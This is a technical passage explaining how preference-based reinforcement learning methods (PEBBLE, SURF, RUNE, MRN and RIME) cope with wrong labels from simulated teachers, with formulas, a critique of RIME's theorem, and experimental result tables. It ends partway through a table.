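The number of labels needed to detect that order rises quickly. Score each answer as +1 if it favours the better clip and −1 if it favours the worse one. The average score is $1-2\varepsilon$, which is 1 for a perfect teacher and 0.4 at ε = 0.3. Random variation in the average of $n$ answers shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. To make a signal of 0.4 stand out from the variation as clearly as a signal of 1, $n$ must grow by a factor of $1/0.4^2$, or about 6. In general, the number of labels grows roughly as

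$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2},$$

which is 1.6 at ε = 0.1, 2.8 at ε = 0.2, 6.25 at ε = 0.3 and 25 at ε = 0.4.

The formula can also be used in reverse to find how many error-free labels a noisy set is worth. Walker's 500 labels at ε = 0.1 are worth about 320 error-free ones, and the 1,000 labels at ε = 0.3 are worth only 160. Cheng and colleagues doubled the number of labels for the higher error rate, but keeping the information constant would have taken four times as many.

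On the locomotion tasks, PEBBLE's returns closely follow the equivalent number of clean labels. The five Walker results in the table above correspond to 80, 160, 180, 320 and 360 clean labels, with returns of 230, 431, 490, 749 and 656 respectively. Only the last two are out of order, and the variation between runs is large enough to account for that. Quadruped shows the same pattern, with returns of 125, 165, 171, 292 and 212 as the equivalent number of clean labels rises from 320 to 1,440.

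The Button Press results do not fit the formula, which implies that 20,000 labels at ε = 0.2 carry as much information as 7,200 clean labels, and 10,000 labels at ε = 0.1 as much as 6,400. The success rate was 26% with the first set and 93% with the second, so a lack of information cannot explain the difference. Memorised errors are a more likely cause. The formula assumes that the learner averages over its labels, which a network that fits each label separately does not do. For such a network, more labels from the same teacher also mean more errors to memorise, so using the labels better may help more than collecting more of them.

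Myopic is different because no labelling budget corrects its errors. Where its weighting reverses the order of two clips, it gives the wrong answer every time, so with more answers about that pair the best-fitting gap grows without limit in the wrong direction. Even so, PEBBLE lost little to Myopic in Cheng and colleagues' runs. It scored 763 on Walker, against 877 with Oracle and 749 with Mistake at ε = 0.1. On Quadruped it scored 623, about the same as with Oracle and more than twice its return with Mistake at ε = 0.1. On Button Press it succeeded in almost every episode. Myopic can misjudge only clips whose quality changes partway through, and these may be uncommon on these tasks. Whether an error averages out is therefore a poor guide to how much it lowers performance at a realistic budget, which also depends on how many pairs it affects and how clearly one clip in each pair is better.

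### Three methods designed to need fewer labels

SURF (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) makes extra labels from the reward model's own predictions. The replay buffer holds an almost unlimited supply of pairs that no teacher has judged. If the reward model gives one clip in such a pair more than a 99% chance of being preferred (99.9% on some tasks), SURF trains on that prediction as if it were the teacher's label. Each training batch starts with four unjudged pairs for every labelled one, but SURF discards those below the threshold. It also cuts slightly shorter pieces out of the labelled clips and gives them the original label, assuming that a small shift would not change the teacher's preference. With an error-free teacher, SURF needed 400 labels to match SAC on a task in which the arm opens a window, while PEBBLE needed 2,500.

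In SURF, one wrong label can lead to more. Once the reward model has memorised it, the model may confidently make the same mistake on similar pairs, which then pass the threshold and enter the training data. Park and colleagues used the threshold because they knew that inaccurate pseudo-labels could do serious harm, but a confident prediction can still be wrong. Shortened clips made from a mislabelled pair also carry its wrong label. Pseudo-labels could in principle also dilute the teacher's errors, if the model's confident predictions were right more often than the teacher's labels. Park and colleagues tested SURF only with an error-free teacher, so their results do not show which effect is stronger.

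RUNE leaves the labels alone and changes what the agent explores. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus to the learned reward wherever the networks in the reward ensemble disagree:

$$r^{\text{total}}_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}} + \beta_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t.$$

The first term is the average of the networks' outputs and the second is their standard deviation. The weight $\beta_t$, which is unrelated to the teacher's rationality constant, starts at 0.05 and decays at a rate $\rho$. The bonus sends the agent towards behaviour that the teacher has rarely judged, so that later questions cover it. With an error-free teacher and 10,000 labels on Sweep Into, RUNE raised PEBBLE's success rate from 80% to 100%. On Button Press, PrefPPO succeeded 51% of the time with the bonus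 and 10,000 labels, compared with 46% without the bonus and with 20,000 labels. With wrong labels, the networks may also disagree because they have memorised different errors, and the bonus would then draw the agent back to states the teacher misjudged.

MRN uses each label twice. In *Meta-Reward-Net* (NeurIPS 2022), Liu, Bai and colleagues observe that the critic can also predict the teacher's answers. They take the critic's estimate at the first step of each clip and put the two estimates into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the summed rewards. To update the reward model, MRN copies the critic and trains the copy for one step on the current learned rewards. It measures how well the copy predicts the teacher's labels, then changes the reward model in the way that would have improved those predictions. The real critic and the policy then train on the revised rewards. The reward model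 also keeps its usual loss on the labels, so a wrong label misleads it both directly and through the critic.

Cheng and colleagues ran all three methods with the Mistake teacher. These are the averages over five error rates up to 0.3, with ten runs at each rate:

| Task | PEBBLE | RUNE | MRN | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 692 | 584 | 537 | 211 |
| Cheetah | 605 | 424 | 539 | 341 |
| Quadruped | 209 | 153 | 140 | 126 |
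| Button Press | 50% | 27% | 43% | 43% |
| Sweep Into | 19% | 15% | 15% | 16% |
| Hammer | 26% | 12% | 6% | 11% |

PEBBLE has the highest average on every task. Cheng and colleagues say that some other methods matched or beat it at low error rates but fell behind as the rate rose. They conclude that designing a method to need fewer labels makes it depend too heavily on the labels' quality.

MRN provides the best evidence for this conclusion, because Cheng and colleagues also ran it with Oracle. With perfect labels, MRN beat PEBBLE on Walker (914 to 877), Quadruped (683 to 620) and Hammer (67% to 37%), and both succeeded every time on Button Press. With wrong labels, MRN fell behind PEBBLE on all four tasks. This suggests that the wrong labels caused it to fall behind, although each Oracle result comes from only five runs.

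SURF's results are harder to interpret. It averaged 211 on Walker, too far below PEBBLE's 692 for chance to explain. Multiplying errors would produce a gap this large, but Cheng and colleagues report no results for SURF with Oracle, so some of the gap could come from their setup. SURF's deficits are smaller on the robot arm, and all four methods did so poorly on Sweep Into that the differences there mean little.

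RUNE fits the conclusion least well. Its bonus is small, at most about 0.05 per step, and fades quickly. Cheng and colleagues set the decay rate to 0.001 for Walker. If $t$ counts single training steps, the bonus shrinks to a thousandth of its starting size within 7,000 steps, and the labelling sessions are 20,000 steps apart. In that case, RUNE was practically the same algorithm as PEBBLE for nearly all of its training on Walker, yet it scored 108 points lower on average. Something other than the bonus, such as variation between runs or differences in the code, probably accounts for much of that gap.

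PEBBLE is a counterexample to the general claim. It was also designed to save labels, and it beat PrefPPO on most tasks in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Much of its saving comes from reusing the agent's experience rather than the teacher's answers. SURF and MRN get more training out of each answer, including the wrong ones.

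## RIME: keeping, dropping and flipping suspect labels

PEBBLE trains its reward model on every label the teacher gives, and the labels that contradict the model most strongly also change it the most. RIME, which Cheng and colleagues presented at ICML in 2024, filters the labels before this training step. It is named after its two additions to PEBBLE, a denoising discriminator and a warm start for the reward model. The discriminator compares each label with the reward model's own prediction for the same pair. It keeps a label that is close to the prediction, drops one that is far from it, and flips one that the model predicts has almost no chance of being correct. RIME doesn't require a second answer from the teacher or a known error rate.

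### Small losses as a sign of correct labels

The filter relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) demonstrated this tendency on handwritten digits and small photographs. If most of a teacher's labels are correct, the network learns the pattern in those labels first, and a wrong label keeps a high loss until the network memorises it.

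Small-loss selection uses this delay by continuing training only on the labels the network already fits well. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes the criterion as widely adopted in image classification. One version drops a set share of the labels. Adaptive denoising training, which Cheng and colleagues adapted for comparison with RIME, discards the labels with the largest losses, up to 30% of the total. That limit suits an error rate of 0.3, but at a rate of 0.1, discarding 30% would remove at least two correct labels for every wrong one. RIME instead sets a threshold on the loss, so the number of dropped labels can vary with the data.

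Researchers on image classification have found two weaknesses in the criterion. First, a correct label on a difficult example also has a large loss. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) describes the resulting trade-off, in which a strict threshold discards correct labels and a loose one lets wrong labels in. Second, in *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025), the loss separated correct from wrong labels well only early in training. On photographs with 40% wrong labels, at one of the thresholds tested, its F-score (a combined measure of how many labels a method catches and how often it is right) fell from 0.49 after 10 passes through the data to 0.29 after 60, by which time the network had started to fit the errors.

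### Measuring how far a label departs from the prediction

RIME measures the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a label $\tilde y$ and the model's prediction $P$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde y \,\|\, P) = \sum_{i} \tilde y(i)\,\ln\frac{\tilde y(i)}{P(i)},$$

where $i$ runs over the two possible answers and a term with $\tilde y(i) = 0$ counts as zero. A label that names a winner puts all its weight on one answer. Only one term remains, and it equals $\ln(1/p)$, or $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the chance that the model gave to the teacher's answer. This is the same number as the cross-entropy loss. A label that the model gave a 90% chance has a divergence of 0.11, one with a 50% chance has 0.69, and one with a 5% chance has 3.0.

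The two measures differ only for ties. The lowest possible loss on a tie label is 0.69. The KL divergence subtracts this amount, so it is zero when the model predicts 50%.

### The theorem and its proof

Cheng and colleagues justify the filter with a theorem. Suppose the model's loss on the correct label is at most $\rho$ for every pair. Then a flipped label has a divergence of at least

$$-\ln\left(1-e^{-\rho}\right) \;\approx\; -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

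Let $p$ be the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A loss of at most $\rho$ means $-\ln p \le \rho$, so $p \ge e^{-\rho}$. The wrong answer therefore has probability $1-p \le 1-e^{-\rho}$, and taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives the bound. For small $\rho$, $1-e^{-\rho}$ is close to $\rho(1-\rho/2)$, which gives the approximation on the right.

| Largest loss on a correct label, ρ | Smallest chance given to a correct answer | Smallest divergence of a flipped label | Approximation |
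|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 0.69 (ln 2) | 50% | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.15 | 0.31 |

With $\rho = 0.1$, every correct label has a divergence of at most 0.1 and every flipped one has at least 2.35, so any threshold between those values separates them perfectly. With $\rho = 0.5$, the gap runs from 0.5 to 0.93, and it closes at $\rho = \ln 2$. With $\rho = 1$, correct labels can have divergences as high as 1 and flipped ones as low as 0.46, so no threshold is guaranteed to separate them.

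A loss below $\ln 2$ means that the model assigns the correct answer a probability above 50%. The theorem therefore guarantees a clean separation only if the model already ranks the two clips correctly in every pair. With such a model, a filter would be largely unnecessary, because the program could discard every label that contradicted the model's ranking.

The proof also assumes that, for a mislabelled pair, the model assigns a high probability to the answer the teacher should have given, even though it was not trained on that answer. This assumption is reasonable while the model is learning general patterns, but it fails once the model has memorised the wrong label. If the model assigns a memorised wrong label a probability of 95%, the divergence is only 0.05, and the filter cannot distinguish that label from a correct one.

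Cheng and colleagues extend the proof to pairs whose correct label is a tie, but this extension appears to contain an error. One function in the proof rises from zero and then falls back to zero, so it is never negative over that range, but they conclude that it is never positive. Suppose the model gives one clip of a truly equal pair a 90% chance of winning. The loss on the correct tie label is 1.20, and with $\rho = 1.20$ the theorem implies that any corrupted label has a divergence of at least 0.36. But a corrupted label that names the favoured clip as the winner has a divergence of only 0.11. The error does not affect the main experiments, because the Mistake teacher never uses tie labels.

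### The working thresholds

During training, the program cannot compute $\rho$ as the theorem defines it, because it does not know which labels are correct. RIME instead uses the largest divergence among the labels used in the last update. A single wrong label or difficult pair can raise this maximum. For example, if the model gives a correct answer a 40% chance, $\rho$ is at least 0.92. Difficult pairs are common because disagreement sampling picks comparisons on which the reward networks differ.

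Small-loss selection is also harder when the data change during training. An image classifier trains on a fixed collection of pictures, but a reward model keeps receiving clips of behaviour that did not exist at the previous session. When a walker first manages a proper stride, the model has no experience of strides, so a correct label favouring one may have a large loss. Rare categories of image can cause a similar problem. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that for two uncommon classes of skin image, the correct labels had larger losses than most of the wrong ones, so small-loss selection tended to exclude the correct labels.

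RIME therefore adds a margin to the theoretical bound. It keeps a label if its divergence is below

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t\, s_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The first two terms are the theorem's approximation, with $\alpha$ set to 0.5. The third is the uncertainty term, in which $s_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the standard deviation of the divergences. Cheng and colleagues expected unfamiliar clips to make the loss fluctuate. The standard deviation then rises and raises the threshold, so correct labels on new behaviour are more likely to be kept.

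The weight $\beta_t$ falls linearly from 3 to 1, which makes the filter more tolerant early in training, when the model is least reliable. On the locomotion tasks, it falls by 1/30 per training step of the reward model and reaches 1 after 60 steps; on the robot-arm tasks, it takes 600 steps. Cheng and colleagues recommend that it reach 1 within the first third to half of the reward model's training, which lasts about 150 to 200 epochs (passes through the labels) on Walker.

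The RIME paper also tests disagreement among the three reward networks as a measure of uncertainty, which gives each pair its own threshold. This worked less well on Walker, perhaps because disagreement jumped at every labelling session and made the filter too lenient towards new labels.

The upper threshold is fixed at $3\ln 10$, or 6.91. If a label is above it, meaning the model gave that label a probability of less than one in a thousand, RIME trains on the opposite label. RIME leaves labels between the two thresholds out of that update but keeps them in the stored dataset. It applies the rule to the whole dataset again at the next session, so a dropped label can return if the model's prediction changes.

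### Four labels through the filter

Suppose, late in training, $\rho = 0.5$, $s_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.5$ and $\beta_t = 1$. The lower threshold is then $0.69 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.44$, so RIME keeps any label to which the model assigns a probability above 24%. In the table below, the gap is the summed predicted reward of the clip the teacher preferred, minus that of the other clip.

| Pair | Gap | Chance of the teacher's answer | Divergence | Result |
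|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 90% | 0.11 | Keep |
| B | −0.85 | 30% | 1.20 | Keep |
| C | −2.9 | 5% | 3.00 | Drop |
| D | −7.6 | 0.05% | 7.60 | Flip |

The label on pair A agrees with the model and changes it little. The label on pair B contradicts the model's ranking, but not strongly enough for the filter to reject it. Its loss gradient has a size of 0.70, so it can still correct the model if the model is wrong. The label on pair C would have had a gradient of 0.95, but RIME drops it, so it has no influence on the model. If $\beta_t$ were still 3, the threshold would be 2.44 and RIME would keep any label with a predicted probability above 9%, but it would still drop the label on pair C.

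Once reversed, pair D's label matches the model's prediction of 99.95%. Its gradient is only 0.0005, so it hardly changes the model at that point. It may still keep the prediction from drifting as training on other pairs changes the network's weights. Cheng and colleagues say that flipping uses the labels more fully and makes the model's predictions more confident, and it improved the scores in their tests.

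A flipped label is the model's own prediction used as training data. SURF does the same with pairs that no teacher has judged, and on some tasks it uses the same confidence level of 99.9%. RIME goes further by overruling answers the teacher gave. For two 50-step clips, the model reaches 99.9% confidence when their average predicted rewards per step differ by only 0.14, on a scale from −1 to 1.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the lower threshold settled at 0.972 on Walker and 0.711 on Button Press. RIME therefore dropped labels to which the model assigned a probability below 38% on Walker and below 49% on Button Press. On Button Press, that meant dropping almost every label that contradicted the model's ranking.

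The Button Press figure also shows that $\rho$ had risen above $\ln 2$ by then, so the theorem no longer guaranteed that the filter would separate correct labels from wrong ones. The uncertainty term cannot be negative, so the first two terms added up to at most 0.711, which is only possible if $\rho$ is above that limit. RIME still worked well on the task, so the filter can be useful where the theorem does not apply, but the evidence for this comes from experiments. Fixed thresholds between 0.5 and 1.3 all did worse on both tasks, although some were close to the values at which RIME settled. The tolerance early in training therefore seems to matter as much as the final setting.

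### The first session

Before the first labels arrive, there is no previous update from which to measure $\rho$, so RIME sets it to infinity. As $\rho$ grows, the $\rho/2$ term in the lower threshold rises much faster than the $-\ln\rho$ term falls, so the threshold also goes to infinity and RIME keeps every label.

This works only because RIME uses the approximation. The exact bound, $-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})$, falls towards zero as $\rho$ grows, and a threshold of zero would reject everything. The approximation is lowest at $\rho = 2$ and then rises, reaching 2.7 at $\rho = 10$, where the exact bound is almost zero. A model that fits some of its labels very badly therefore gets a more lenient filter, which is sensible in practice but does not follow from the theorem.

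In the first session, the model trains on every mistake in its first batch. On Walker with an error rate of 0.3, about 30 of 100 labels are wrong. RIME then measures $\rho$ on the fitted model and uses it to filter the next batch. Suppose the largest divergence is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The theoretical part of the threshold is only 0.34. With $\beta_t$ near 3, the uncertainty term adds 1.5, which is most of the total, and RIME keeps labels to which the model gives more than a 16% chance. With $\beta_t = 1$, the cutoff would be 43%.

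RIME keeps labels with a divergence below the lower threshold and flips those above the upper one. If the lower threshold is higher than the upper one, as it is when infinite, a label can meet both conditions. With a lower threshold of 8 and an upper one of 6.91, for example, a label with a divergence of 7.5 enters the training data twice, once as the teacher gave it and once reversed. Cheng and colleagues do not say which version should take precedence. If both stay in, their losses add up to exactly twice the loss of a tie label, which pulls the prediction towards 50%.

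This can also happen after the first session. If the model fits every label it used so closely that $\rho$ falls below 0.001, the theoretical part alone exceeds 6.91. A standard deviation above 2.3 would have the same effect while $\beta_t$ is close to 3. In the experiments, RIME's thresholds settled far below this level, so the overlap probably matters only at the start.

### When the model is confidently wrong

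A strong contradiction between label and prediction has two possible causes. Either the teacher made a mistake or the model did, and the filter always attributes it to the teacher. Whether this is a good bet depends on which of them is more accurate. Let $q$ be the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly at a given level of confidence, and suppose that the teacher's errors are independent of the model's. The share of contradicting labels that are really wrong is then

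$$\frac{q\,\varepsilon}{q\,\varepsilon + (1-q)(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With an error rate of 0.3 and a model that is right 90% of the time, 79% of the contradicting labels are wrong, and dropping them is worthwhile. If the model is right only 70% of the time, 50% of them are wrong. With an error rate of 0.1 and a model that is right 80% of the time, only 31% are wrong, so most of the suspect labels are correct. A contradicting label is more likely to be wrong than right only when the model's accuracy, $q$, is greater than the teacher's, $1-\varepsilon$. The filter is therefore harder to justify when the teacher is careful.

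When the model is wrong, the filter removes the labels that could correct it. Suppose several wrong labels in the first session favoured a walker that hops on one leg, and the model now gives hopping a 97% chance of beating a proper stride. In the next session, the teacher correctly prefers the stride. In PEBBLE, that label would have a gradient of 0.97 and would strongly correct the model. In RIME, the label's divergence is 3.5, which is above the threshold of 1.44 from the earlier example, so the program drops it. A mistaken label in favour of hopping has a divergence of 0.03 and is kept. The model becomes more confident, and if it reaches 99.9%, RIME starts flipping correct labels to wrong ones. Meanwhile, the agent practises hopping, so more of the clips show it.

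Cheng and colleagues recognise this danger of self-confirmation. They note that selection methods tend to accumulate errors from their own incorrect choices, and they introduced the warm start partly to give the filter a better initial model. Another selection method, DISC, failed in a related way in the medical-image benchmark. Its network fitted wrong labels early in training, which lowered its confidence in some correct labels, and DISC then excluded those correct labels.

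*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single model can be biased in its estimate of which labels are wrong, and it has separate reward models select labels for one another. According to the paper, RIME averages its reward models' predictions when selecting labels. Averaging can correct an error that only one network makes, but it protects less against errors that all of them share. RIME's three networks may share errors because they learn from the same labels.

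### Which teachers suit the filter

Cheng and colleagues designed the filter for the Mistake teacher because it had done the most damage in earlier experiments, and they expected a solution to the hardest case to work in easier ones too. This teacher's reversed labels on clear pairs are easy to spot by their high losses, and its errors follow no pattern that the network could learn early.

Stoc poses a different problem, because most of its errors fall on close pairs. If a perfect model gives the better clip a 60% chance, a wrong label has a divergence of 0.92. RIME would keep that label at Walker's final lower threshold of 0.972 but drop it at Button Press's 0.711. Dropping it does harm, because the frequency of Stoc's errors reflects the size of the gap between the clips. If the filter removes all the minority answers, the remaining labels are unanimous, and training widens the predicted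 gap beyond its true size.

The filter handles the Equal teacher better than a rule based on loss would. With a threshold of 0.972, the filter drops a tie label only if the model gives one clip more than about a 96% chance of winning. Flipping a tie has no effect, since (0.5, 0.5) reversed is the same label.

RIME's filter does not suit the Myopic teacher, because this teacher's errors are consistent. If a behaviour usually goes wrong in the same part of a clip, the teacher misjudges it the same way each time, and the reward model may learn the misjudgement as a general pattern. The wrong labels then have small losses, so the filter keeps them, and it may even drop correct labels that contradict the pattern. The filter can help only where the bias partly averages out, so that the wrong labels stand out from the rest. RIME still scored high with Myopic, but PEBBLE, which has no filter, had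 also lost little performance with this teacher.

Other errors can hurt RIME's performance more than Myopic's do. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tested RIME with teachers whose mistakes depended on the two clips, including one built to make errors with a low KL divergence. Many of these teachers lowered RIME's scores more than uniform noise did at the same error rate. In an additional test on Walker, the teacher made its errors on pairs of similar clips. The researchers told the learner the error rate and had it ignore that share of its labels, starting with the most similar pairs. This consistently beat RIME alone, which suggests that RIME's own filter had been letting harmful labels through.

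## RIME: the warm start and the test results

RIME filters labels using the reward model's predictions, but the reward model has learned very little in the first labelling sessions. The warm start, RIME's other addition to PEBBLE, trains the reward model before any labels arrive. Cheng and colleagues also meant it to stop the agent from losing much of what it learned during exploration once it starts training on the learned reward, as happens in PEBBLE.

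### The drop after exploration

By the end of exploration, the agent has a policy that produces varied movements and a critic (or Q-network) that estimates how much novelty will follow from each action. PEBBLE keeps the policy but resets the critic to random weights, because the critic estimates a reward that the agent will no longer receive. The reward model also starts from random weights and has only the first session's labels to learn from.

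At an error rate of 0.3, about 30 of Walker's first 100 labels are wrong. The new critic learns from a reward model trained on these labels, and SAC shifts the policy towards actions the critic rates highly. If those ratings are poor, the policy soon loses the movements it learned during exploration. Cheng and colleagues plotted the resulting drop in return on Walker and Quadruped, using 20,000 steps of pre-training and 30% wrong labels. With the warm start, the return fell less and recovered sooner. A slow recovery also uses up labels, because the teacher keeps answering questions while the agent relearns how to move.

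### Fitting the reward model to novelty

The reward model's outputs lie between −1 and 1, but the exploration reward $r^{\text{int}}$ has no such limits. RIME therefore rescales it:

$$r^{\text{int}}_{\text{norm}}(s_t) = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r^{\text{int}}(s_t) - \bar r}{3\sigma_r},\; -1+\delta,\; 1-\delta\right).$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the exploration rewards. The clip function moves any value outside the two limits to the nearer limit, and $\delta = 10^{-8}$ keeps the result strictly between −1 and 1. If the mean is −1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a state with an exploration reward of −0.4 gets a normalised reward of 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. A state with an exploration reward of 1.0 would get 1.33, which the clip function reduces to just under 1.

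While the agent explores with this normalised reward, RIME trains the reward model to predict it by minimising the squared error. When the first labels arrive, the reward model already approximates the reward that the critic learned from, so the critic's estimates are still valid and RIME can carry over the policy, the critic and the reward model together. The labels then gradually change the reward model from a measure of novelty into a measure of task success, and the critic adapts with it.

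### What novelty can tell the filter

Cheng and colleagues argue that a warm-started reward model contains more information than a random one, which makes the filter more accurate at the start. This is plausible on most tasks. To predict novelty, the network has to distinguish between postures, and it can reuse those distinctions when it learns from labels. On Walker, the novel postures may also partly coincide with the ones the task rewards. An untrained walker spends much of its time on the ground, so upright postures are rare and score high for novelty. A label that ranks a standing walker above a fallen one would then match the model's prediction from the start.

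Novelty does not measure progress toward the goal, however. A cheetah that runs backwards can reach states as unusual as one that runs forwards, but only running forwards earns the true reward. A robot arm can reach a rare position without touching the button. Huang and colleagues say that this kind of exploration has difficulty finding a useful signal on hard tasks, so a reward model trained on it would be of little use to the filter.

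The warm-started model can also make wrong predictions with high confidence. A state whose novelty is one standard deviation above average has a target reward of 0.33. If one 50-step clip averages 0.42 standard deviations more novelty than another, its summed reward is 7 higher, and a model that has learned the targets well gives it a 99.9% chance of being preferred. If the teacher prefers the other clip, the label's divergence exceeds RIME's flipping threshold. Even if the teacher was right, RIME would keep both the original label and its flipped copy in the first session, and the two together act as a tie. A network with random weights usually predicts close to 50%, so it would rarely cause this conflict. Cheng and colleagues do not report how often it occurred.

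### Scores against PEBBLE

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with the Mistake teacher on six tasks at five error rates from 0.1 to 0.3, with ten runs at each rate. The table gives the averages and standard deviations over all 50 runs.

| Task | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 692 ± 193 | 838 ± 133 |
| Cheetah | 605 ± 127 | 602 ± 96 |
| Quadruped | 209 ± 107 | 416 ± 181 |
| Button Press | 50% ± 30 | 86% ± 23 |
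| Sweep Into | 19% ± 30 | 52% ± 43 |
| Hammer | 26% ± 32 | 42% ± 42 |

RIME doubled PEBBLE's return on Quadruped and made large gains on Button Press and Sweep Into, but it gained nothing on Cheetah. Cheng and colleagues do not explain the exception. One possible reason is that Cheetah's exploration phase lasted 2,000 steps, compared with 9,000 on the other tasks, which left less time for the warm start. Wrong labels also hurt PEBBLE less on Cheetah than on most tasks, so RIME had less room to improve on it.

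On Hammer, RIME's mean success rate is 42%, and its standard deviation is just as large. The standard deviation would be 49 points if every run either always succeeded or always failed, so many runs must have been close to one extreme or the other. Part of the spread comes from combining five error rates, but someone training a single agent should not expect it to succeed 42% of the time. RIME's lead over PEBBLE on this task is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

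### Which part does the work

Cheng and colleagues switched off parts of RIME to see how much the warm start and the filter each contributed. They averaged every result over five runs.

| Parts in use | Walker, ε = 0.1 | Walker, ε = 0.3 | Button Press, ε = 0.1 | Button Press, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (PEBBLE) | 749 | 431 | 93% | 22% |
| Warm start only | 821 | 483 | 93% | 26% |
| Filter only | 688 | 457 | 97% | 65% |
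| Warm start and flipping | 886 | 492 | 90% | 35% |
| Warm start and dropping | 842 | 693 | 97% | 51% |
| Everything (RIME) | 909 | 741 | 100% | 80% |

On Walker at ε = 0.3, the warm start alone added 52 points and the filter alone added 26, but together they added 310. On Button Press, the filter alone produced 43 of the 58 percentage points that RIME gained. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of labels. Walker's 1,000 labels are too few to train a good reward model from random weights, so the filter depends on the warm start. Button Press has 20,000 labels, enough for the reward model to become useful without it.

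At ε = 0.1 on Walker, adding the filter without the warm start lowered the return from 749 to 688. The difference is small compared with the standard deviations of 123 and 148, so it may be due to chance. It could also be real, because the filter is likely to help only when the model is more accurate than the teacher, and after a random start and 500 labels, the model may rank fewer pairs correctly than the teacher's 90%. With the warm start, adding the filter raised the return from 821 to 909.

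Dropping labels mattered more than flipping them on Walker at ε = 0.3, while Button Press benefited from both. Cheng and colleagues say that flipping always brought some improvement, but their results include one small exception. At ε = 0.1, flipping alone lowered the success rate on Button Press from 93% to 90%.

The warm start trains the reward model early and keeps the critic, but these tests don't separate the two changes. Early training should help the filter by giving it a better first reward model, and keeping the critic should help even when every label is correct. Testing each change separately would show which one matters more.

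### Other remedies for wrong labels

Cheng and colleagues also compared RIME with four methods from image classification and other fields, each of which they added to PEBBLE.

- **Adaptive denoising training (ADT)** drops a gradually rising share of the labels with the largest losses, up to 30%.
- **Mean absolute error (MAE)** replaces the cross-entropy loss with the absolute difference between the label and the prediction.
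- **Taylor cross-entropy (t-CE)** replaces the loss with an approximation that cannot grow without limit.
- **Label smoothing** moves every label slightly towards a tie.

MAE and t-CE both come from the series

$$-\ln p = (1-p) + \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} + \frac{(1-p)^3}{3} + \dots,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the teacher's answer. The first term alone is the MAE loss, and Cheng and colleagues used the first four terms for t-CE. With these losses, a label that contradicts a confident prediction has less influence. For a label with a predicted probability of 5%, the gradient with respect to the gap between the clips is 0.95 under cross-entropy, 0.18 under t-CE and 0.05 under MAE. The drawback is that a correct label has just as little influence when the model is confidently wrong.

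At ε = 0.3, the methods scored as follows:

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| PEBBLE + ADT | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| PEBBLE + MAE | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| PEBBLE + t-CE | 548 | 234 | 36% | 20% |
| PEBBLE + label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

The table lists PEBBLE's score on Quadruped as 125, the same as its result with half the labels. PEBBLE scored 165 with the full 4,000 labels, so the table probably overstates how much the other methods gained on that task.

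ADT came closest to RIME and nearly matched it on Quadruped and Button Press. Much of RIME's lead may come from its warm start, rather than from the moving threshold that Cheng and colleagues credit. In their ablation, RIME's filter without the warm start scored 457 on Walker and 65% on Button Press, below ADT's 572 and 74%. ADT might do as well as RIME if it had a warm start too. However, ADT's 30% limit happened to match the error rate in this test, which may have helped it.

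### The other simulated teachers

RIME also did well with the Oracle, Equal, Skip and Myopic teachers, which do not flip labels at random. Cheng and colleagues did not test it with Stoc. In this table, each pair gives PEBBLE's score and then RIME's, averaged over five runs. On Button Press, both methods succeeded almost every time.

| Task | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 → 959 | 931 → 955 | 904 → 951 | 763 → 952 |
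| Quadruped | 620 → 678 | 743 → 784 | 776 → 756 | 623 → 688 |
| Hammer | 37% → 56% | 53% → 54% | 55% → 55% | 48% → 71% |

The filter could have lowered scores here by removing correct labels, but RIME scored at least as well as PEBBLE in nearly every case. The Oracle teacher gives no wrong labels for the filter to remove, yet RIME still beat PEBBLE by 81 points on Walker, most likely because of the warm start.

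RIME's largest gain on Walker was 189 points, with the Myopic teacher, even though RIME's filter is poorly suited to consistent errors like Myopic's. The warm start could account for part of this gain, as it probably does with Oracle. The filter may also help where Myopic's bias averages out across clips, because some of the wrong labels would then have high losses.

Chance may also have contributed to the Myopic gain. PEBBLE's five Walker runs with Myopic had a standard deviation of 166. A single run 415 points below the other four would produce that spread and lower the average by 83 points. On Hammer, RIME did better with Myopic than with Oracle (71% to 56%), which the filter can hardly explain. Cheng and colleagues ran their ablation only with the Mistake teacher, so the cause of the Myopic gain is uncertain.

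### How many labels RIME needs

The main results make RIME look less sensitive to the error rate than it is, because Cheng and colleagues doubled the label budget from ε = 0.2 upwards, and on Hammer at ε = 0.3 they quadrupled it to 80,000. They also tested RIME with a constant budget:

| Task and basic budget | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.3, larger budget | PEBBLE, ε = 0.3, basic budget |
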